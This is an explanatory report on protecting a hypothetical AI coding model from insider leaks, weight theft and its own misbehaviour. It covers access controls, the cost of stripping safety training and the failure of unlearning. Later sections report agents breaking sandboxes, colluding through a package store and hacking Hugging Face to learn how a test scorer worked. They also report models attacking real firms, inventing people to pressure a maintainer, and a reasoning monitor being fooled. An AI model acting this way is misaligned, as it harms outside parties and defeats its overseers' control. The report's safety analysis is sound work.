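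For Mender, the most damaging thing an employee remembers might be a jailbreak that the red-teamers have found and nobody has fixed. The employee could pass it on in one sentence, saving an outsider the 40 hours it takes to find one. The owners can limit how many people know about open jailbreaks, and fixing a jailbreak makes knowledge of it useless, but neither measure works for a general understanding of where the filters are weak.

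RAND's main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that each employee knows only part of it. This limits what one person can leak but slows research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Conference rooms also need protection from insiders. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an engineer at the company with planting it, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. According to the criminal complaint, he was near the room about six times in September without permission to use it (AP, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*).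 A door that opened only for authorized people might have kept the recorder out. The room had no camera until after the recorder was found.

Controls on what employees may discuss can discourage them from reporting dangers. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after investigating whether they had leaked model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said talking to the outside group METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

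Anthropic tells employees in advance to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. A written list like this lets honest employees know what they may say, but it can't stop a determined leaker.

### Copying files

The best-documented case of copying involves documents rather than model weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. Google discovered the uploads only in late 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in China as the head of a company.

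Ding's lawyer argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them (The Hacker News, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup*, 2026). The jury convicted him anyway, but such broad access was a real weakness. Limiting each document to people who needed it would have reduced what Ding could take, and software that blocked uploads to personal accounts could have kept him from taking the rest.

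Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building. Access logs are much less useful if employees can create false entries for one another.

The same controls apply to an employee who copies Mender's weights, but they have to work before the copy leaves the company's servers.

### Controls that one person can't switch off

Some restrictions work on employees, provided that no employee can remove them alone. The simplest is to keep the filters on by default. Most of Mender's staff can use the same version as customers, so someone who steals a typical employee's login also gets no more hacking help than a customer does.

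When a test requires that the filters not block anything, they can still score every exchange. The 200 hacking tasks will set off many alarms, but the owners know which tasks to expect, so a reviewer outside the testing team has reason to ask about any alarm that matches no planned task. The logs must go to a system where the testers can't delete them.

Staff can also receive access for a particular job and then lose it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this "just-in-time" access in the third of their five security levels, which is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders. If five testers each need the unrestricted version for six hours a week, their access totals 30 person-hours a week. Permanent access for 40 people would total 6,720, and a stolen login would work at any time.

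RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state agencies, includes approval by two people. At Mender, one employee could write a change to a filter without being able to deploy it, and someone on another team could review and deploy the change without being able to edit it. In an emergency, one person should be able to shut off a tool or restore the last approved version, but loosening a restriction should always require two people.

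The rule must also protect itself. If one administrator can add names to the list of approvers, that administrator can approve a change using an invented colleague. Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. Suppose a secret number s unlocks the filter settings. A computer picks another random number, a, and gives employee number i the share

s + a × i

Any two employees can work out s from their shares, because two points determine a straight line. One employee alone can learn nothing about s from a single share, because a line through that point can start anywhere. Practical systems use more elaborate versions, in which two people can approve a change without putting the whole secret on one computer.

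### From 40 people to five

Mender's owners should ask each of the 40 employees what they use the unrestricted version for. The answers might look like this.

| Staff | Why they have access | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 testers | They run the hacking tasks and measure bypasses | The unrestricted version, during tests |
| 12 filter engineers | They study what the filters miss | Saved answers from the testers' runs |
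| 16 software engineers | False blocks interrupted their work | The ordinary version, or the one for approved security professionals |
| 7 others | They supervise testers or used to be testers | No access |

Only five people need access. Suppose each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. The table shows the chance that misuse succeeds when one person can act alone and when two dishonest people have to cooperate.

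| People with access | One can act alone | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

The last column is too optimistic, because honest approvers make mistakes. If they approve one bad request in five, the chance for five people is about 0.1%, a hundred times higher than in the table. Dishonest people also aren't independent, since one may recruit another. Two-person approval still helps, but how much depends mostly on whether the second person reads the request.

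With five testers, one reviewer could read most of the 30 hours of logs each week. If all 40 people used the version for six hours a week, they would produce 240 hours of logs, and the reviewer would have to rely on samples. The reduction also has drawbacks. A filter engineer who needs a new answer may have to wait a day for a tester, and a spy agency can focus its recruiting on fewer people.

The owners must count everyone who can get access, as well as those who have it now. If five people have access and eight administrators can add themselves to the list, the total is 13, and the chance that at least one person misuses the access rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

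The owners could test all this by asking a trusted employee to spend a week trying to break the rules. The employee would run an unplanned hacking task on the unrestricted version, loosen a filter on their own, publish a harmless test key, and copy a dummy file the size of the weights to a personal account. For each attempt, the owners should record whether anything stopped it and how long it took anyone to notice.

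### What an outside judge should ask for

Companies rarely publish enough for an outsider to assess any of this. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for those plans. Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report that covers an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Each item of evidence below comes from their proposal and is paired with an answer that should worry an assessor.

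| Evidence | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Number of people who can use, fine-tune or copy each model, including retired ones | The count leaves out administrators who can give themselves access |
| Number of people with a reduced-filter version | Nobody knows, or it is everybody on a large team |
| Dangerous abilities compared with those of public models | The company tested only the version it released |
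| Logging of internal use | Users can delete their own logs |
| Approval by several people for sensitive operations | The rule is written down, but no software enforces it |
| Break-in tests that simulate an insider with outside help | The testers had no staff rights |
| Past violations and security incidents | None, because nobody looks for them |

Delaney's team recommend a new report every three months, and another within 14 days of any change that undermines the case that internal use is safe. They want the material on insiders to go to regulators confidentially, because it would also help a malicious employee. A business choosing an AI supplier would therefore not see this material, but it could ask for the headcounts and an independent auditor's opinion on the rest.

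A good risk report may still show that a company's defences are inadequate. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give employees working with a state's intelligence service as an example of such insiders. If a company claims it can stop them, a judge should ask to see the tests behind the claim.

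## People who steal the weights

Suppose a thief copies Mender's weights onto a rented server. The filters, the tool allowlist and the sign-in page are programs on the company's machines, so they stay behind. Even a probe that reads the model's activations works only if whoever runs the model also runs the probe. The thief can also connect the model to any tool. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) says that a thief could likewise run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without the safeguards the companies apply for customers.

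Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that using such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know how the model's parts fit together, which the file's structure may reveal.

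Someone who steals the weights therefore gets everything the filters blocked. At Mender, a thief who also removed the refusals would get as much hacking help as an employee with the unrestricted version.

### Refusals that travel with the file

A model's refusals are part of its weights, so a thief who steals the weights gets the refusals too. Open-weight models show how long those refusals would last, because anyone who downloads one has the same access as a thief. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported that, on a single processor, stripping the safety training took one minute for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 and 30 minutes for a version with 70 billion weights.

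Removing refusals from a larger model costs more, but not much more. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) examined a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion weights. An expert spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The model kept nearly all its abilities.

A thief can remove a model's safety training more easily than the fine-tuning customers who did so with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, because no company screens the thief's training examples or filters the model's answers. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres from states, Thiergart (2025) counts the loss of safety training among the worst consequences of a theft, well above the loss of expensive intellectual property.

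Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that their methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training, each a small update to the weights. If the Kimi figures are typical, refusals would delay a competent thief by about a day.

### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

Since the safeguards don't work once the weights are stolen, the company has to prevent the theft. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts on security and AI, and listed 38 ways a thief could get closer to the weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others involve wiretaps, bribes, tampered equipment or an armed break-in. One tool is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

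RAND sorts attackers into five levels of ability and describes a matching level of security for each. The table compares the levels on one route of attack, exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software that runs the model.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds on this route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Regular software updates, access logs |
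| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Faster updates, outside security reviews, weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Crime groups, industrial spies, insiders | Very little code that touches the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on an isolated network, mathematically checked hardware, eight layers |

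An amateur has less than a 20% chance of success on this route, and the most capable state has more than 80%, according to RAND's announcement of the study. Experts estimated these chances for a single operation against a company with only level 1 security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain. RAND used a five-point scale, and "less than 20%" is presumably its lowest point, so an amateur's real chance may be close to zero.

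Extra layers help a lot against a strong attacker. If a state had an even chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. This assumes the layers are independent, which takes work. At Mender, one administrator's stolen login might open three of the layers.

Good security on one route doesn't compensate for bad security on another. Suppose thieves have five independent routes to Mender's weights, each with a 5% chance of success. At least one route then works about 23% of the time, and closing one completely only reduces that to 19%. Thieves who find a forgotten copy on a test server can bypass all the security on the main one. Mender's owners should therefore begin by listing every copy of the file and everyone who can read it, then hire an outside team to try to steal a dummy file through the routes that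 look weakest.

RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about how to stop states. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anybody. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open to attackers at the top two levels but not to those at the first three, so a company that has dealt only with criminals may never have defended against these routes.

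### Fewer programs near the file

A narrow interface can help prevent theft if it reduces the number of people and programs that handle the weights. At RAND's third level, authorized employees use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and any program that reads the file does as little as possible. One of Mender's testers could then type in hacking tasks and read the answers without being able to open the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called that impractical. Better interfaces make this dispute less important because fewer people need access to do their jobs.

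The restrictions on Mender's customers don't by themselves protect the weights from theft. The tool allowlist helps only if the tools run on separate machines from the weights, so that an attacker who hijacks Mender can't use it to read the weights. Fine-tuning can increase the risk, since every full copy made for a customer is another file to guard. If the owners let a bank run Mender on the bank's own servers, the safety of the weights would also depend on the bank's security.

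The size of the weights also makes them harder to steal. Suppose Mender's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. But customers receive only text, so Mender needs much less outgoing bandwidth than that. If each of its 20 million monthly requests returns 40 kilobytes of answers and edits, the average flow is about 0.3 megabytes per second, and a limit of one megabyte per second would leave room for busy hours. Copying the weights at that limit would take nearly 12 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and every customer lost service.

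RAND includes limits like this, enforced by hardware, in its fourth security level. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously disrupt legitimate work. A limit has to cover every connection out of the building, including those used for backups and for loading new versions, and it doesn't stop someone who walks out with a disk.

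### What the leading companies can stop

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. A company can keep stored weights on an isolated network, but a model in use has to be connected to its customers, and RAND thought securing that connection needed more research. In 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on level 5, still considered it an open question whether a company could serve a model at that level.

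RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) answers that it could, for a limited set of customers. The report describes a data center that companies could build with proven technology to run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Designers check the most important components with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design behaves as specified.

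The building would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials. It would be a poor fit for Mender, because its owners adjust the filters often and a million users need constant access. RAND advises moving to detailed design and prototypes next, so the building's security is still untested in practice.

The leading companies appear to be well below level 5. The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

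Other evidence makes it plausible, however. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections for weights to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not designed to stop states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop them.

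Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a list of programs allowed to run, and hourly sign-ins for powerful accounts. These are sensible measures, but the public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. A business that relies on Anthropic can't tell from the list whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data covers every machine that holds a copy of the weights.

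Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of weights. Anthropic says that no security incident prompted the delay. The 18,000 fixes are evidence of effort, but they don't show how many flaws remain or how many of the fixed ones could have given an attacker access to the weights.

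Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes to its models' abilities. Stricter identity checks and better defences against copying through the interface make unfiltered answers harder to get without stealing the weights. A spy agency that could once have opened a few hundred accounts may decide that a break-in is now the better option. So whenever Mender's owners tighten access or the filters, they should check that the weights are still protected well enough.

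### Known thefts

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaked after the developer had given out copies, not through a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. Mender's owners would take the same risk if they let a bank run its own copy.

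There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of outside hackers stealing a leading closed model's weights. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview in April did so with a stolen access key and took no weights, according to The Next Web. The Israeli news site ynet points out that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. RAND says most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to use it quietly.

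### Removing the ability instead

A company that can't rule out theft can try to make the weights less useful to a thief by removing the model's dangerous abilities. The cheaper way is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but it often fails. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested models treated with a leading unlearning method and found that training them on ten unrelated examples brought back most of their hazardous abilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the models so much, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

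*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) confirmed this in another way. Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge, as refusal training does, and a thief can undo both.

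Leaving the material out of the original training works much better. O'Brien's team used automated filters to remove documents about biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The models lost no ability on unrelated subjects. When the team then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps, they still substantially resisted learning it. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

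A thief could get the computing power to train a stolen model more easily than the text. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training on 300 million tokens would take one modern processor about nine hours and cost perhaps $30. But 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, as much as in 2,000 long books, and few criminals could collect that much relevant text. A state with its own weapons scientists might already have it, but might also need the model's help less.

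Filtering also has a weakness that hostile training would not reveal. When O'Brien's team supplied the missing information in the model's input, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it, because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. A thief who connects a stolen model to a collection of scientific papers may therefore recover part of the ability without any training. The easier the dangerous facts are to find, the less protection filtering adds, and it adds little if a good library has them.

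Models with 6.9 billion weights are small by today's standards, so it matters whether filtering still works on larger ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Their models were also small compared with commercial ones, but the trend is encouraging.

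Some evidence also comes from a larger model. OpenAI filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which has 117 billion weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. But without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the filtering and how much from gpt-oss being a weaker model.

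### What Mender could do without

Biological weapons are a relatively good subject to filter out of training data, because part of the danger lies in specialized facts that most users never need. But a model trained on little information about dangerous viruses will be less useful to people who develop vaccines against them.

Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary competence. Anthropic said in April that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Removing documents about hacking from the training data would leave most of those improvements in place. Mender explains crashes using a skill that attackers also rely on, so removing that skill would make Mender worse at its job.

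Suppose they trained a version of Mender without any text about exploiting flaws. It might solve 90 of the 200 hacking tasks instead of 120, but repair only 500 of every 1,000 known security flaws instead of 700. In January, a thief with this reduced version could solve 10 more tasks than with the best open-weight model, compared with 40 more using the full version. By June, when open-weight models solve 110, the thief would gain nothing from the reduced version and only 10 tasks from the full one. Users would have 200 fewer of every 1,000 flaws repaired for as long as they used the reduced version.

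Given those numbers, the owners should keep Mender's security skills and spend the money on protecting the file, especially in the first months after a release. They should leave out the dangerous biology, though, because hardly anyone asks a software assistant how to grow a virus and most users would lose nothing. Customers who write laboratory software are the exception, and the owners could test the reduced model on their work before releasing it.

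The owners should also measure how much of a removed ability a thief could restore. They could give two specialists a copy of the weights on an isolated machine, a month, $10,000 for computing and a collection of published papers, then test the model with and without the papers. The test should use harmless questions that call for similar knowledge, so that it doesn't produce a dangerous model. If the model with the papers does nearly as well as an unfiltered one, the main effect of the filtering is that the thief has fewer refusals to remove, and the owners still have to treat the weights as dangerous.

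## The model itself

Even if Mender is misaligned, it can act only through its four tools and its answers. This makes it easier to contain than someone who steals its weights and runs it elsewhere, unless Mender finds a flaw in the software that enforces these limits.

Mender may well find a way around its restrictions, because it gets far more attempts than any human attacker. It handles 20 million requests a month, in many copies at once. If one request in a million ended with Mender doing something its restrictions should prevent, there would be 20 breaches a month. The owners can't ban this adversary without closing the service. Mender also has the right skills, since the unrestricted version solves 120 of the 200 hacking tasks, and a program that confines Mender may have the same kinds of flaw as the software in those tasks.

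### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program leaking it. Lampson pointed out that, besides using files and messages, a program could hide information in the bill for its services or signal to another program by changing how heavily it loads the computer. He called leaks like the changing load "covert channels" because they were not designed to carry information.

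Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other. Few useful programs can work that way. If a confined program calls another, the second must be trustworthy or confined too, so a single shared service can undo the confinement.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, considered an AI that might be far more intelligent than people but would act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that this "Oracle AI" might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. One reason is that people act on answers, so a persuasive oracle could get a person to do something it has no tool to do itself.

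In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that companies could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and none would need long-term goals of its own. He also thought developers could readily avoid collusion between AI systems, for example by giving them different knowledge and roles.

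Mender resembles one of Drexler's services because it repairs a project and then stops. But it runs as many copies of one general-purpose model, which have the same knowledge and would understand each other easily. Similar agents, each with its own bounded task, caused the most serious incident of 2026.

### What each restriction covers

The tool allowlist limits what Mender can do directly. The owners wrote the list to guard against hijackers, but it works just as well against the model itself because it doesn't depend on why the model made a call.

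An allowlist can't prevent harm done with the permitted tools. Mender is allowed to edit code, so it could write a repair that contains a new flaw, and a user who approves the edit adds the flaw to the product. If Mender put flaws in 1,000 repairs and users caught 90% of them, 100 flawed repairs would reach the product, even if Mender never called a forbidden tool.

Misuse filters screen for forbidden subjects, so they can miss a model pursuing an unintended aim that doesn't involve one. For example, Mender might delete a failing test so that its repair appears to work. Nothing in that exchange concerns hacking, so it should not trigger the filters. They help only when the unintended action is also forbidden, such as breaking into a server.

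Gating restricts which people may use the model, so it doesn't constrain a model that is already running. Other companies' gates may not stop the model either. Many accept an access key as proof of identity, and a model that finds a key can use it as easily as a person can.

None of these restrictions deals with the danger that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described. Mender could recommend an unsafe piece of software to every user who asked, and the users would install it themselves.

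### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared internal store of software packages. The store could connect to the internet, which made it the kind of shared service that Lampson warned about in his rule.

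The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this set. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing group METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to leave each other messages in the package store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were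 copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package store. By July 13, according to OpenAI, they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

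Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had worked out how to calculate the test's flags. But they had read the test's public description and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks without the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

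Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. But over 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". The first agent treated this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it.

These agents broke three limits, which OpenAI had enforced to very different degrees. They defeated the software that blocked direct internet access. They were also supposed to work separately, but the package store let users see each other's activity, so the agents could start exchanging messages with the ordinary permissions OpenAI had given them. The third limit, to use only the intended flaw, existed only in their written instructions.

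OpenAI also missed several chances to prevent the attack. An internal team noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through the package store, and staff decided to let it continue. After the store failed on July 4, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the flaw that had allowed this, rebuilt the store and resumed the hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

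OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

### Cases where the internet was open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude got into the systems of real organizations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this restriction existed only in the prompts, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open.

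Three models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. In four runs it obtained passwords and several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognized in every run that the company was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It had reasoned earlier that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
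- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but we can't infer from that how often Claude would attack a real system if it came across one, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the other runs offered the same opportunity.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now thinks its models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real (Anthropic, 2026). The later assessment also covers a fourth incident, from January, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as severe.

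The best evidence that Mythos 5's attack was not just an honest mistake comes from an experiment. Anthropic restarted the model partway through the attack, after editing the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had only been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner.

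Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials. Anthropic considers the hacking incidents more severe, but not a new kind of misalignment.

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet open and the companies' hacking filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

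That comes to nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for much of the activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. No allowlist or filter stopped the attempt, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

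It is unclear how much of this the instructions prohibited. AISI says it didn't specifically tell the agents not to exploit their internet access or deceive people. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI says both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. These statements could both be true if the prompt banned some uses of the internet and didn't mention others. AISI's sandbox held, but this is weak evidence of its strength, because no agent tried to break out and, with internet access, they had little need to.

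| Case | Limit that should have applied | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internet access | Sandboxes and network controls | Enforced, but agents defeated it |
| OpenAI, contact between agents | Separate sandboxes | A shared package store left a gap |
| OpenAI, methods allowed in the test | Use only the intended flaw | Stated only in the instructions |
| Anthropic, July review | No internet access | Stated in the prompt, but misconfigured |
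| AISI | Limits on internet use | Absent, except for any rules in the prompt |

OpenAI's case is the clearest example of agents defeating an enforced barrier. It proves that this can happen, but we can't estimate from one case how often good isolation fails. Anthropic's July cases and those from AISI mostly show what models do when no barrier stops them.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

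In all these tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that are on in the versions customers use. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It offers three kinds of evidence, some more convincing than others.

OpenAI's weakest claim is that its hacking filters would have flagged the agents' work on high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. But those tasks require working attacks, so the filters would also have flagged an agent that did only what it was assigned. They would have stopped the test without distinguishing the assigned hacking from the attack on Hugging Face.

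OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before the software carries them out, is more relevant. When OpenAI tried it on some of the agents' runs, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The test assessed what the agents were doing, but OpenAI calls the results preliminary and already knew what it was looking for.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. Models did so less than 1% as often with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product as with the simpler instructions used for research. That is a large improvement for a change that was partly just better wording. But 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and it took only one agent to find Hugging Face access keys and post them for all the others. When agents can share what they find, making each one a hundred times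 less likely to attack may reduce the overall chance of an attack by much less.

Anthropic reports similar results for its own incidents. Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated.

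Filters against hacking would probably have done nothing about Fable 5's price-fixing. All the strongest evidence that existing filters work comes from incidents of models hacking, the behavior those filters are designed to detect.

The missing safeguards explain much of why nobody stopped the agents, and perhaps some of why so many took part, but that doesn't justify relying on a sandbox. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that companies need several controls that fail independently. Detection also has limits. AISI noticed its problem on July 28, three days after the activity began. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as warning that detection after the fact will not be enough.

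Others doubt that better security can solve the problem. Researchers told Axios that stronger controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). A critic on LessWrong argues that OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly prosaic (*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*). One of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the company's response is adequate.

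### Overzealous models and models with their own aims

A model can exceed its limits because it pursues its assigned task too hard or because it has some other goal. The incidents of 2026 look mostly like the first kind. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview in an earlier risk report. It did not believe that model had "dangerous coherent goals" of the kind that would raise the risks it was assessing, but it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

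OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. They began by trying to pass their own tests, but some later collected passwords and access for the group, which didn't clearly help with their own tasks. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. OpenAI quotes one agent as saying "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

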